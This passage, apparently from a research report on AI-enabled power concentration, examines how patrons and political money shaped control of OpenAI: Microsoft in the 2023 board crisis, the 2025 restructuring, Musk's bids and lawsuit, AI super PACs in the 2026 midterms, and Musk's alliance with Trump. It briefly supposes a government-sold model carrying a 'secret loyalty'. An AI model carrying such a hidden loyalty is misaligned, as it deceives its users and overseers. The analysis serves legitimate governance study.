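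On balance, Microsoft was closer to an ally. Nadella feared that Altman and Brockman would start a new company or join Google or xAI, and said the worst outcome would have been OpenAI's people leaving for Microsoft's competitors. That gave Altman considerable bargaining power over Microsoft, even while it was helping him defeat the board. Meyer (2023), in *The OpenAI outcome is pretty ideal for Microsoft*, judged that Microsoft had done very well. It kept its main AI supplier, under a chief executive it had helped reinstate, but it couldn't choose OpenAI's directors.

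A patron could help an insider escape formal control without directing the insider or sharing their aims. About a day after the board dismissed Altman, Microsoft was preparing to employ him, though it did not yet know in any detail why the board had acted. Its motive was commercial. When Musk's lawyer asked why none of the directors Nadella had suggested came from a safety background, Nadella said he hadn't thought safety was the problem.

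An investor with billions at stake might similarly back a chief executive who was planning something much worse, just to keep the company together. But the directors had accused Altman of dishonesty and poor management. If they had instead published evidence of a secret loyalty in a model sold to the government, Microsoft would have faced serious legal risks in hiring him, and far fewer employees would probably have wanted to follow him.

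### Funding that depended on a new structure

The crisis made investors want to change OpenAI's structure. Fortune (2025) reported that they told Altman they never again wanted the nonprofit's board to be able to jeopardise their investment.

Their next contracts tied funding to that demand. According to press reports at the time, the investors who provided $6.6 billion in October 2024 could ask for it back if OpenAI didn't convert its for-profit arm within two years. In March 2025, SoftBank agreed to lead a round of up to $40 billion, which could shrink to $20 billion if OpenAI hadn't restructured by the end of the year. The documents GeekWire reviewed confirm that a SoftBank-led financing depended on meeting that deadline.

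In December 2024, OpenAI proposed roughly what investors wanted. A public benefit corporation would run the business, and the nonprofit would become a separate charity with a minority stake and no control.

Investors couldn't approve this plan by themselves. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, had begun a review in October 2024. Under Delaware law, the attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, which in OpenAI's case means all of humanity. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, supervised the nonprofit's charitable assets in his state. In April 2025 a group of nonprofits, labour leaders and foundations petitioned him to protect those assets.

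On 5 May 2025, OpenAI abandoned the plan to end nonprofit control. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) attributes this to "engagement and prompting" by the two attorneys general. This is plausible because either official could have gone to court and delayed the restructuring past SoftBank's deadline, though Jennings's office had an interest in taking the credit. On 15 May, OpenAI was still defending its revised plan, and accused the petitioners of "serious misconceptions" in its *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025).

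The deadline probably strengthened Microsoft as well, because OpenAI needed its consent to the restructuring before it could collect all of SoftBank's money.

### What the attorneys general obtained

OpenAI completed the restructuring on 28 October 2025. Not For Private Gain compares the result with the old structure and the abandoned plan:

| | Structure from 2019 | December 2024 plan | October 2025 outcome |
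|---|---|---|---|
| Nonprofit's control of the company | Full control of management | Only a minority shareholder's powers | Appoints all directors and can veto safety decisions |
| Directors' priority | The mission | A balance between the mission and shareholders | The mission alone on safety and security; otherwise a balance |
| Investors' profits | Capped | Uncapped | Uncapped |
| Nonprofit's financial claim | About 2%, plus all profits above the cap | About 9% to 19% | 26%, plus a right to more shares if the price rises more than tenfold |

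Investors got the uncapped profits they wanted, but they didn't get rid of the nonprofit. Its safety committee can stop OpenAI from releasing a model, even one that meets the company's own risk limits. The committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, can't be a director of the company, though he can attend its board meetings.

The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) would make it harder for a patron to take control quietly. The nonprofit must give the state at least 21 days' notice before agreeing to a change of control or giving up its sole right to appoint directors. The state can hire experts to review the deal at the nonprofit's expense. The notice period would give the attorney general time to go to court, but not the power to veto the deal.

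When the restructuring closed, the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation held 26% of the company and Microsoft roughly 27%, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*. Other investors and current and former employees held the remaining 47%.

Shareholders did gain one power over the board, the ability to remove directors by a two-thirds vote. However, shareholders other than the Foundation can't remove more than a third of the board in any 12 months. If every share counts equally, removing a director against the Foundation's wishes would have taken about 90% of the other shares at closing. Microsoft could have blocked this, because the remaining shareholders held only 47% of all shares. Even if a removal had succeeded, the Foundation would have chosen the replacement.

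The larger weakness is that the Foundation and the company have almost the same directors. Robert Weissman, of the advocacy group Public Citizen, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory" because the nonprofit had never visibly imposed its values on the business. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* describes the directors as largely deferring to Altman.

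There has been some independent oversight since then. Kolter testified that his committee had twice formally asked for a model to be delayed and had met no resistance, according to Not For Private Gain (2026). But by September 2026, OpenAI hadn't named a second director to serve only on the nonprofit's board, which it had promised to do within a year of the restructuring. The two people it had added to both boards each run a company that is a significant OpenAI customer.

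Not For Private Gain points out that if the Foundation's directors are loyal mainly to the company, their power over appointments chiefly protects them from large shareholders such as Microsoft. An outside patron who wanted influence over OpenAI would then gain little by buying more shares, and would probably gain more from a friendship with Altman.

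## Elon Musk's attempts to control OpenAI

Elon Musk co-founded OpenAI in 2015, gave it much of its early money and co-chaired its board with Altman, who was then his friend. In 2017 Musk tried to take control of the lab and failed. He later founded a competitor, sued OpenAI and tried to buy it. None of this was an attempted power grab, but the court exhibits are useful evidence because they show what a very rich backer asked a lab for and why he didn't get it.

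### What his donations bought

Musk gave OpenAI about $38 million between 2016 and 2020, according to the undisputed facts in Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers's January 2026 ruling, *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment* (FindLaw). This included $5 million a quarter in 2016 and 2017, and $12.7 million for office rent. In a court filing, OpenAI (2025) put the total donations it received over the same period at $133.2 million, so Musk provided about 29%. His share was much higher early on. Greg Brockman's notes from November 2017 record Musk complaining that he hadn't expected to provide 70% of the cash contributions.

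In return, Musk got a board seat, regular progress reports and some help for Tesla, his car company. OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out* (2026) recounts that several researchers spent significant time on Tesla's self-driving software at his request, and that he then recruited one of them.

Musk didn't get shares or a written contract that let him veto changes to OpenAI's structure. He had given the money through intermediaries, mostly *donor-advised funds*. Donors to these funds get an immediate tax deduction but give up ownership of the money, and can only advise the fund on where to send it.

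### The 2017 negotiations

By mid-2017 the founders thought building AGI would take billions of dollars, far more than they could raise in donations, so they began to discuss forming a for-profit company. Musk had already suggested an ordinary company with a parallel nonprofit in November 2015, according to emails published by OpenAI (2024).

Musk wanted 50% to 60% of the shares, the chief executive's job and initial control of the board. Investors in the first funding round, mainly Musk, would appoint four directors. Ordinary shareholders would elect three, in practice Altman, Brockman and Ilya Sutskever. Musk wrote that he would "unequivocally have initial control of the company", but that this would change quickly as the board grew. On a board of 16, his four directors would have a quarter of the votes, the share he called his minimum.

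However, adding a director would require the agreement of all but one of the existing directors, so any two could block an appointment. If Musk's four directors stayed loyal to him, they could keep the board at seven, and so keep their majority, indefinitely. Musk may well have meant to give up control, but these terms wouldn't have required him to.

Brockman and Sutskever nearly accepted the plan. On 20 September, they wrote to Musk and Altman that it gave Musk a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI", even if he didn't currently want it. Musk had told them that their greatest power was their ability to leave. They disagreed, arguing that once the company was on track to build AGI, the company would matter much more than any individual. This is close to Forethought's later argument that a leader with advanced AI can do without allies. Brockman and Sutskever also had doubts about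 Altman, and asked why he cared so much about being chief executive and how AGI related to his political goals.

Musk replied the same day that discussions were over and that he would stop funding OpenAI until they made a firm commitment to stay. He stopped the quarterly payments but kept paying the rent. The investor Reid Hoffman covered salaries and running costs, according to an OpenAI post quoted by TipRanks.

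In October, an intermediary told Brockman and Sutskever what Musk would count as a commitment. Musk wanted two more board seats, a promise that they wouldn't quit for some time, and an agreement not to poach staff. OpenAI says they never agreed to these terms.

### The Tesla proposal and Musk's departure

In early 2018, Musk suggested attaching OpenAI to Tesla, which would be its "cash cow". PC Gamer quotes him calling this "the only path that could even hope to hold a candle to Google". By OpenAI's account, the lab would have immediately had a budget of $1 billion, about 26 times everything Musk ever donated to it. It would also have become part of a company that Musk ran, where OpenAI's team didn't want to work.

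Musk left the board that February. In December, he told his former colleagues that OpenAI had no chance of being relevant compared with Google without a dramatic change, and that it needed "billions per year immediately or forget it".

Seven months later, Microsoft invested $1 billion in exchange for a claim on up to $20 billion of profits, the exclusive right to supply OpenAI's cloud computing, and a one-year exclusive licence to sell one model. It didn't ask to run the company. OpenAI says it also offered Musk shares in the new for-profit arm several times, and he declined.

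### The $97.4 billion bid

Musk founded xAI in March 2023 and first sued OpenAI in February 2024. A year later, while OpenAI was planning to end its nonprofit's control, he led a group of investors that bid for OpenAI's operating assets. They offered $97.375 billion and asked for access to the company's books and records and an answer by 10 May 2025 (Mathews, 2025, *Read the full letter of intent Elon Musk's lawyer sent to OpenAI*). They expected to pay entirely in cash and didn't make the deal conditional on borrowing (Fortune, 2025).

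Musk's partners in his bid for OpenAI were xAI, the investment firms Valor Equity Partners, Baron Capital, Atreides Management, Vy Capital and 8VC, and the investment fund of the Hollywood executive Ari Emanuel. Musk said he wanted OpenAI to be "the open-source, safety-focused force for good it once was" (Ghaffary and Metz, 2025, *'OpenAI is not for sale'*). But xAI might have merged with OpenAI if the bid had succeeded, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited by Fortune (2025).

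Altman refused Musk's bid within hours and offered to buy Twitter, which Musk had renamed X, for $9.74 billion. Musk's lawyers then told the court that he would withdraw the bid if OpenAI stopped its conversion. OpenAI's board replied that this condition made the offer "not a bid at all", according to The Vibes, and unanimously rejected it on 14 February.

A hostile bidder for an ordinary company can bypass the directors by offering to buy shares from the shareholders. OpenAI's nonprofit had no shareholders, so Musk could make his offer only to its directors.

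### How a failed bid can raise the price

Musk's bid for control of OpenAI made the company's restructuring harder. Obsolete's *Why Did Elon Musk Just Offer to Buy Control of OpenAI* explains that a nonprofit must receive fair market value for any assets it gives up. The value of the nonprofit's control of OpenAI and claim on future profits was very uncertain because nothing like them had ever been sold. Musk's large cash offer was some evidence of what a buyer would pay.

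The directors didn't have to accept the bid. A charity's board has to consider its mission as well as the price, and could reasonably conclude that selling to a competitor would harm the mission. But Robert Bartlett, a Stanford law professor quoted by Ghaffary and Metz, said the board couldn't ignore the bid when valuing the nonprofit's assets. An attorney general would want an explanation if the board turned down $97.4 billion and then gave up the same assets for $40 billion.

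OpenAI planned to pay the nonprofit in shares, and was then discussing new investment from SoftBank at a valuation of up to $300 billion. At that valuation, a 25% stake would have been worth $75 billion, about $22 billion less than Musk's $97.4 billion offer. Matching the offer would have taken about 32% of the company, and the additional 7% would have reduced the share left for current and future investors. Musk could therefore make OpenAI less attractive to investors without spending any of the money he had offered.

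Musk's lawyer, Marc Toberoff, said the charity had to be "fairly compensated" and that the group would match or exceed any higher bid, according to Newser's *OpenAI Board Rejects Bid by Musk-Led Group*. But a competitor's bid is an imperfect guide to value. Musk might have been willing to pay extra to remove a rival, and he could name a high price at little risk if he expected the board to refuse.

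After the restructuring, OpenAI valued the nonprofit's 26% stake at about $130 billion. That was more than Musk had offered, and the nonprofit kept control. Musk's bid may have helped the nonprofit get this result, but it is hard to say how much, because OpenAI's valuation had risen to about $500 billion by then and the two attorneys general had also been pressing for better terms.

### The messages with Mark Zuckerberg

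A week before the bid, Musk exchanged texts with Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive. Musk was then leading DOGE, the Trump administration's cost-cutting effort. Zuckerberg wrote that DOGE seemed to be making progress and that his teams were ready to remove content that threatened Musk's staff or exposed their personal details, and he offered to help in other ways. Musk asked whether Zuckerberg was open to "bidding on the OpenAI IP with me and some others", according to an exhibit described by Fortune (2026).

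Zuckerberg suggested discussing it live, and Musk said he would call the next day. OpenAI said in a filing that neither Zuckerberg nor Meta signed the letter of intent or took part in the bid, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk Tried to Enlist Zuckerberg to Help Finance OpenAI Bid* (2025).

The court released the messages shortly before the 2026 trial. Musk's lawyers asked the judge to exclude them as "tangential and prejudicial", according to Engadget's *Mark Zuckerberg offered to 'help' Elon Musk with DOGE in 2025*. On a page about Musk on its website, OpenAI has since accused Musk and Zuckerberg of coordinating "repeated attempts to undermine" its mission. The messages fall well short of showing this, since they contain an invitation and some friendly interest but no agreement. Meta competes with OpenAI, so Zuckerberg had a reason to want it weakened, but also a reason not to give its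 models to xAI.

### Musk v. OpenAI

Musk dropped his first lawsuit in June 2024, the day before a hearing, and filed a new one in federal court that August. He and xAI eventually made 26 claims against OpenAI, many of which the judge dismissed early on. In March 2025 she refused to block OpenAI's for-profit restructuring while the case continued. She considered it "a toss-up" whether OpenAI had ever held Musk's donations in a charitable trust, according to Law360's *Musk Fails To Block OpenAI From Turning Into For-Profit Entity*.

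A *charitable trust* arises when someone gives property for a specific charitable purpose, and the recipient must use it for that purpose. A gift towards a charity's general work doesn't create one. Musk said he had given on the condition that OpenAI stay a nonprofit and be open source. OpenAI said his donations came with no conditions, and that he had no right to sue because he had given through intermediaries. In January 2026 the judge ruled that he could sue, and that a trial should decide whether his donations came with conditions.

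The trial began in late April and lasted three weeks. Musk accused OpenAI, Altman and Brockman of breaching a charitable trust and unjustly enriching themselves, and he accused Microsoft of helping them. He wanted the court to redirect up to $150 billion to charity, undo the for-profit structure and remove Altman from the board. He asked for no damages for himself, according to Fortune (2026).

On 18 May, after two hours of deliberation, the nine jurors unanimously found that Musk had sued too late (Goldman, 2026, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*). He had three years to sue from when he discovered, or should have discovered, the alleged wrongdoing. He filed in August 2024, so the suit was too late if he discovered it, or should have, before August 2021.

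Musk argued that he didn't fully grasp how much OpenAI had changed until 2023, when Microsoft announced a $10 billion investment. But Altman had sent him a term sheet for the for-profit arm in 2018 and a draft of its announcement in 2019. In September 2020, Musk publicly complained that "OpenAI is essentially captured by Microsoft".

The jury's role was advisory, but the judge immediately adopted its finding and dismissed the claims, including the one against Microsoft. The jurors answered only the questions about timing, according to The Decoder (2026). No court has decided whether OpenAI made Musk a binding promise or broke one.

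Musk called the result a "calendar technicality" and said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, according to the Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI*. The judge suggested an appeal would be difficult because the date on which he should have known is a question of fact. No ruling on an appeal had emerged by early December 2026.

Musk's companies have other cases against OpenAI. xAI is appealing the dismissal of its trade secrets suit, according to MLex's *xAI asks US appeals court to reverse dismissal of trade secret case* (2026). In September 2026, Musk's AI business settled an antitrust dispute with Apple over ChatGPT's place on the iPhone but continued its claims against OpenAI, according to Law360's *OpenAI Wants To See Details Of SpaceXAI's Deal With Apple*.

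### A donor enforcing a promise

The reading most favourable to Musk is that he gave money to a charity whose leaders misled him about what it would become. The day after Musk cut off funding in 2017, Altman told him that he remained "enthusiastic about the non-profit structure". Brockman also said he wanted to continue with it.

But in his private notes from that November, Brockman wrote that they couldn't say they were committed to the nonprofit, because "if three months later we're doing b-corp then it was a lie" ("b-corp" meaning a public benefit corporation). He thought that converting without Musk would be "pretty morally bankrupt". He also wrote that "it would be nice to be making the billions", and he testified in 2026 that his stake in OpenAI was worth about $30 billion, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026).

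In 2019, OpenAI moved its staff and nearly all its intellectual property into the for-profit arm. The nonprofit would receive the remaining profits only after investors had made more than $250 billion. The judge saw no evidence that Altman had told Musk about the transfer or the size of that cap on investors' profits. In 2018, Microsoft executive Kevin Scott had wondered whether OpenAI's big donors knew about its commercial plans.

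Musk's later actions are consistent with this reading. He asked for the $150 billion to go to charity, and he offered to drop his bid if OpenAI stopped its conversion.

### A competitor seeking control

In OpenAI's view, Musk objected to a for-profit company only because he wasn't in charge of it. He had such a company registered in September 2017 as OpenAI's proposed new structure, a few days before the talks collapsed.

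Musk's lawyers quoted him as insisting on a call that OpenAI remain a "philanthropic endeavor". OpenAI published more of the notes from that call, which show Musk asking how to "transition from non-profit to something which is essentially philanthropic endeavor" and also some kind of for-profit company. OpenAI also says that Brockman's remark about a lie was a reason for rejecting Musk's terms, because he and Sutskever thought it would be dishonest to accept them and then convert anyway.

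The timing also supports OpenAI's account. Musk didn't sue until he had a competing lab, and that lab was part of the bid. The remedies he wanted would have removed OpenAI's leader and probably frightened off its investors, though they wouldn't have put him in charge. OpenAI called him a "frustrated commercial competitor" and filed counterclaims for unfair competition, which the judge left for a later phase of the case.

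The emails make it very hard to believe that Musk opposed a for-profit OpenAI on principle. But they don't settle whether OpenAI deceived him, because people can break their promises to someone who wants control of a charity. He may also have acted both on principle and from a desire for control. Each side chose which documents to emphasise, and Brockman's notes read quite differently in full.

### Why his money gave him so little control

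Musk's main mistake was to give money without getting binding rights in return. In 2017 he was one of several directors, and the others could refuse his terms. Microsoft had a contract that let it block major decisions. Musk might have got something similar in 2016, when OpenAI relied on him for most of its cash. Instead, he had to argue in court about the meaning of old emails, and he lost because he sued too late. The University of Western Australia's *Elon Musk sued OpenAI and lost* concludes that the case shows how hard it is to rely on private individuals to hold nonprofits to their duties. The attorneys general of Delaware and California, who had given OpenAI nothing, got more from it than Musk did.

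Musk's money was also replaceable. When he stopped paying $5 million a quarter, another rich person could cover the gap. He had more leverage in early 2018, when OpenAI needed billions and Tesla was one of the few companies that might have provided the money. But Microsoft could provide both the money and the computers, and after it invested in 2019, OpenAI no longer needed Musk.

OpenAI's leaders were also more willing to give Microsoft what it wanted. Microsoft sought profits, licences and a large customer, whereas Musk sought the power that Altman and Brockman held. Lab leaders who can choose between backers will usually prefer the one who leaves them in charge. The backers who get closest to a lab may therefore be those least inclined to restrain its leaders.

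Musk could build his own lab, an alternative very few patrons have. He controls xAI through his 85% of the votes at SpaceX, which gives him more power than he asked for at OpenAI in 2017.

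## What political money has bought

A lab leader who wanted to seize power would need legislators and officials to help, or at least not interfere. Two American cases give some idea of whether rich people can buy that cooperation. AI companies, executives and investors paid for a large campaign in the 2026 midterm elections, and Elon Musk spent more than $250 million helping Donald Trump win the presidency in 2024. Neither was an attempted power grab, but a patron who wanted a compliant government could start in the same ways.

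### The AI industry's super PACs

AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats in the 2026 cycle, according to Stan's *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (2026). The money came mainly from two rival networks.

Leading the Future, a super PAC launched in August 2025, wants light regulation of AI and a single national rulebook that would override state laws. *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026) found that it has received $125 million from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, his wife Anna, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, and the firm's founders, Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz. The two founders gave $25 million each.

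Public First wants stronger AI safeguards. Its nonprofit arm, Public First Action, said in June that it had raised $80 million (Axios, *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million*, 2026). Anthropic has given it $40 million on the condition that none of that money is spent on elections (Sledge, *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, 2026). The condition may not make much difference, because the nonprofit can use Anthropic's money for educational work and spend more of its other donors' money on candidates.

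Meta has its own committees, which focus on state elections because state legislatures have been writing most of the country's AI laws. The largest, the American Technology Excellence Project, backs politicians of both parties who favour AI development and parental control over children's apps. Press reports in February 2026 put Meta's total commitment at $65 million. The $79 million covers only federal seats, so it excludes Meta's spending on state races.

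Only some of these donors are outside patrons. Andreessen Horowitz is an investor in OpenAI, but Brockman is an insider there, and Anthropic and Meta run their own labs. The $79 million total is less than 0.5% of Anthropic's recent quarterly revenue. A lab's leader can therefore pay for a national political campaign without a billionaire's help, so a patron's money is much less valuable to that leader than the patron's friendship with a president.

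### How the money reaches voters

Leading the Future passes most of its money to other super PACs. By early November it had paid out about $52 million, including $20 million to Think Big, which targets Democratic voters, and $20 million to American Mission, which targets Republicans. Each of these two groups has run an advertisement that did not mention AI. In Utah, Think Big praised a Democrat for fighting Trump's MAGA movement. In Texas, American Mission spent about $372,000 on an advertisement calling Chris Gober, a Republican, a "MAGA warrior", according to The Texas Tribune (2026).

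Public First does much the same, with a super PAC for each party. Koltai found that Public First Action had given $15.4 million to its Democratic super PAC, $7.9 million to its Republican one and $1 million to a bipartisan one, which passed nearly all its money on to the other two. Super PACs have to name their donors, but nonprofits like Public First Action don't, so a super PAC's filing can list the nonprofit without showing who funded it.

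Leading the Future also routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations, according to an Intercept investigation summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026). Readers of a filing can learn very little from a new company's name about the people behind it. A watchdog group alleges that the routing broke federal disclosure rules.

These methods would suit a patron who wanted to support a power grab without attracting attention. But they hide donors from voters better than from investigators, who can demand bank records. Journalists also identified the main donors to both networks before the election.

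### The fight over Alex Bores

The networks' most expensive contest was the June 2026 Democratic primary for a House seat in Manhattan. One candidate, Alex Bores, was a state legislator who had co-written the RAISE Act, New York's AI safety law. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that all the super PACs supporting him spent a total of $19 million.

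Bores lost to Micah Lasher, so the side that spent less got the result it wanted. However, according to Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026), Lasher had co-sponsored the same AI law. He also promised to pursue much the same regulation as Bores, and in his victory speech he told both AI companies that he wouldn't take his cues from them. Lasher was the favourite, and Michael Bloomberg, a former mayor of New York, supported him with $10 million. Bores might well have lost even if neither network had spent anything.

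The spending may have had another purpose. Adam Kovacevich, who runs a technology trade group, told Rogelberg that super PACs are partly "sending a signal to other politicians". A hundred members of Congress who fear becoming the next target could influence AI policy far more than one new member could.

Some donors responded to this threat by funding the other side. Jacob Eliosoff, who runs a cryptocurrency fund, said he began donating because he feared a "ruthless" industry group would frighten candidates into silence (Curi, 2026, *AI safety money floods into political races*). By October, AI safety groups and individual donors had spent $48 million on the elections. Money is easy to replace in politics, as it is in business, and one patron's spending can lead an opponent to spend too.

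### The results in November

Among the competitive races in November, Leading the Future spent the most on the Senate race in South Carolina, a state Trump had won by 18 points. Two linked super PACs spent $4.8 million supporting the Republican candidate, Darline Graham. She lost to Annie Andrews, a paediatrician who had called her "Data Center Darline" and wanted a two-year moratorium on new data centres in the state.

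Other results appear in White's *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways* (2026), by a writer who tracks technology companies' political spending:

| Race | Spending by AI groups | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Colorado, 8th District | $600,000 from Public First's network against Gabe Evans | Evans lost |
| Alabama, 2nd District | $960,000 from Public First's network for Rhett Marques in his primary | Marques lost in November |
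| North Carolina, 1st District | $509,000 from Leading the Future for Laurie Buckhout in her primary; $612,000 against her later from Guardrails Alliance, which wants stricter regulation | Buckhout lost in November |
| Maine, Senate | $810,000 from Alliance for a Better Future, a conservative AI group, for Susan Collins | Collins lost |

Leading the Future spent only about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats, and finished with just over $20 million unspent. Brockman had already withdrawn a planned second donation of $25 million, partly because OpenAI's staff revolted. In October, Sam Altman said that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

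The industry had become unpopular. *What the shockingly large Democratic election sweep means for the tech world* (Friedman, 2026) cites a poll in which about three-quarters of voters in Iowa, Michigan and Ohio said they would be less likely to support a candidate backed by an AI super PAC. Such answers are a poor guide to how people vote, especially when the advertisements don't mention AI. But a patron's support can become a liability once voters know about it.

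The money may have had some effect despite these defeats. Democrats gained at least seven Senate seats that night, and most of the losing candidates in these races were Republicans who might have lost by more without the help. In an exit poll, 56% of voters called AI or data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress, but more cited corruption or the cost of living (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *US Midterms Favor Candidates Backing AI Regulation*).

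### Why a 92% success rate can mean very little

Leading the Future was modeled on Fairshake, a super PAC funded by the cryptocurrency industry. In 2024, Fairshake spent $40 million against Sherrod Brown, a Democratic senator from Ohio who chaired the banking committee. Brown lost, and Fairshake took credit and advertised a 91% win rate. In July 2025, with votes from many Democrats, Congress passed the GENIUS Act, which gave the industry the legal framework it wanted for stablecoins (digital tokens tied to the value of a currency).

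This is the best recent example of political money appearing to buy policy, but there are other explanations. Trump had promised to help the industry, his family had its own cryptocurrency businesses, and Brown was a Democrat in a state that Trump won by 11 points.

The high win rate also came largely from Fairshake's choice of races. After the 2026 elections, a spokesman claimed success in 86 of 93 races, or about 92%. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) separates the safe races from the competitive ones. Fairshake's side won all 74 races where it had backed the favourite, but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones.

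If Fairshake's money had made no difference, the favourites would still have won their 74 races, and chance would have given Fairshake about half of the other 18. That comes to 83 wins out of 92, or 90%. Its actual record, on White's count, was 84 wins, or 91%. The comparison is crude, because competitive races aren't coin tosses and 2026 was a bad year for Republicans, but it shows that a high win rate is weak evidence that the money affected results.

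AI super PACs' results in the primaries have the same problem. According to White's *Election results* page, which combines crypto and AI money, the super PACs achieved their goal in 80 of 88 seats, also 91%. Measured in dollars, the success rate was only 72%, because they spent more on the races they were less sure of winning.

White thinks much of Fairshake's influence in Congress comes from fear. If so, a misleading win rate could still be worth paying for, as long as politicians believe it. In 2026, crypto groups spent $64 million trying to keep Brown out of the Senate and he won anyway, which should make politicians less afraid of the next threat.

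### What research finds about votes and access

Political scientists have long struggled to measure how much money affects elections, because donors prefer candidates who are likely to win. Steven Levitt's *Using Repeat Challengers to Estimate the Effect of Campaign Spending* (1994) compared House races in which the same two candidates faced each other more than once, which removes most differences in their ability and appeal. Levitt found that extra spending by either candidate had an extremely small effect on the result.

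*The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (Kalla and Broockman, 2018) combined 49 field experiments, and its best estimate of the effect of canvassing and advertising on people's choice of candidate was zero. Most voters in a general election already know which party they prefer. Money probably matters more in primaries, where every candidate belongs to the same party, and in contests for less prominent offices. *The Effect of Television Advertising in United States Elections* (Sides, Vavreck and Warshaw, 2022) found much larger effects in contests for less prominent offices than in presidential elections. A patron would therefore do better to influence who gets nominated, as Leading the Future tried to do, than to back one party against the other in November.

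The evidence that money buys access is stronger. In an earlier experiment, published in 2016, Kalla and Broockman worked with a political group that asked 191 congressional offices for meetings with its members. All of these members were donors, but the group revealed this only to a randomly chosen subset of the offices. Senior officials were available three to four times as often when they knew they would be meeting donors.

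A donor who gets a meeting with a legislator may still not get the legislator's vote. Stephen Ansolabehere, John de Figueiredo and James Snyder reviewed about 40 studies of contributions and legislators' votes in *Why Is There So Little Money in U.S. Politics?* (2003). In roughly three-quarters of the tests, contributions had no statistically significant effect or had the opposite of the expected effect. Most of this research covers limited contributions to candidates, so it may understate what a super PAC with $100 million could do. It also provides little evidence about obscure decisions that never reach a recorded vote, such as which AI model a ministry buys. A well-connected patron might have the most influence over those decisions.

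### The national AI law the industry didn't get

Leading the Future's main goal is *federal pre-emption*, a national law that overrides state AI laws. An attempt at this failed in 2025, before the super PAC existed. House Republicans added a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws to Trump's budget bill. The Senate shortened the ban to five years and applied it only to states that wanted a share of $500 million in new federal funding, as The Markup (2025) reported. Senators then voted 99 to 1 to remove it.

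In December 2025, Trump signed an executive order that set up a team in the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order can't repeal a state's law, so the industry still needed Congress to act. In November 2026, after more than a year of spending, Leading the Future was still campaigning for a national framework. The group had pointed out that any AI law would need 60 votes in the Senate, and therefore support from both parties.

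This was a visible issue on which governors of both parties wanted to keep their powers, so it was a hard one for donors to win. Donors may find it easier to block a law than to get one passed. Rogelberg notes that delay in Congress suits the super PAC Leading the Future because it keeps labs free of strict federal rules for longer. But delay also leaves in force the state laws the group opposes, and it is hard to credit the group with the delay when Congress often fails to act anyway.

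### Musk's alliance with Trump

Federal filings show that Elon Musk spent about $290 million on the 2024 elections, most of it through America PAC, a super PAC he founded to support Trump. That year the Federal Election Commission, which enforces campaign finance law, decided that super PACs could coordinate door-to-door canvassing with candidates. This let America PAC take over much of the work of getting Trump's supporters to vote.

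Musk later said that Trump would have lost without him. That could be true, but it can't be tested. Kamala Harris would have won the presidency with around 230,000 more votes, in the right proportions, across Pennsylvania, Michigan and Wisconsin. Musk's spending came to more than $1,000 for each of those votes. But some of that money went to other states and to congressional races, and Trump won all seven of the closest states.

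The evidence that Musk got access is much clearer. On his first day in office, Trump set up the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), which Musk led as a temporary government employee. DOGE's staff entered agencies' payment and personnel systems, helped remove tens of thousands of federal workers, and dismantled most of the US foreign aid agency. Very few donors have had this much influence over the daily work of a government. But the White House told a court that Musk had no formal authority to make decisions, and whatever power he had in practice depended on Trump's continued support.

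Musk had less success with Trump's own priorities. He opposed the president's tariffs, which went ahead. He also attacked the budget bill, which increased the deficit and ended tax credits for buyers of electric cars, including Teslas. Trump withdrew the nomination of Jared Isaacman, an ally of Musk, to lead NASA.

Trump and Musk fell out publicly on 5 June 2025, a few days after Musk left the government. Trump suggested saving money by cancelling Musk's government contracts and subsidies, and Tesla lost about $150 billion in market value that day. Musk replied that SpaceX would retire Dragon, the capsule that carries NASA's astronauts to the International Space Station, but took this back within hours. He announced a new political party in July but never built it.

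The alliance has since recovered, at least in part. Musk attended a White House dinner in November 2025, and Trump nominated Isaacman again, this time successfully. In 2026, Musk spent roughly $224 million backing Republicans in Texas alone, according to a Politico tally cited by Friedman, but Democrats won nearly every statewide race there. Democrats will also control Congress from January, so Trump will have less to offer Musk than he did in 2025.

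### Who depended on whom

Trump needed Musk most before the 2024 election. Once Trump won, Musk couldn't take back the money he had spent, and the Constitution bars Trump from being elected again. Musk could still threaten to withhold money from Republicans in Congress, or spend it against them, but this gave him only indirect leverage over Trump. Musk's companies needed federal contracts, launch licences and sympathetic regulators for as long as Trump was in office.

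Musk's protection came from owning SpaceX, which the government couldn't easily replace. After his quarrel with Trump, officials reviewed SpaceX's contracts and decided that most were vital to NASA and the Defense Department, according to press reports in July 2025. Musk would have had this protection even if he had never given Trump money. He was much stronger as the owner of a complementary asset than as a financier or political ally.

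Musk couldn't easily use SpaceX's Dragon spacecraft as leverage over the government, because withdrawing it would have cost SpaceX revenue and given the government a reason to intervene. Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Trump, publicly urged the president to seize the company. Trump didn't, but a president with less reason to fear the courts, or with another supplier ready, might have.

### What would show that money had bought policy

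A change of position is better evidence that money influenced a politician than a favourable vote after a donation, since donors give to politicians who already agree with them. If a super PAC threatened to spend against several sponsors of AI safety bills, and they soon dropped their bills while similar sponsors it left alone kept theirs, the threat would be the most likely cause. The evidence would be stronger still if the legislators' own voters favoured the bills and private messages referred to the money.

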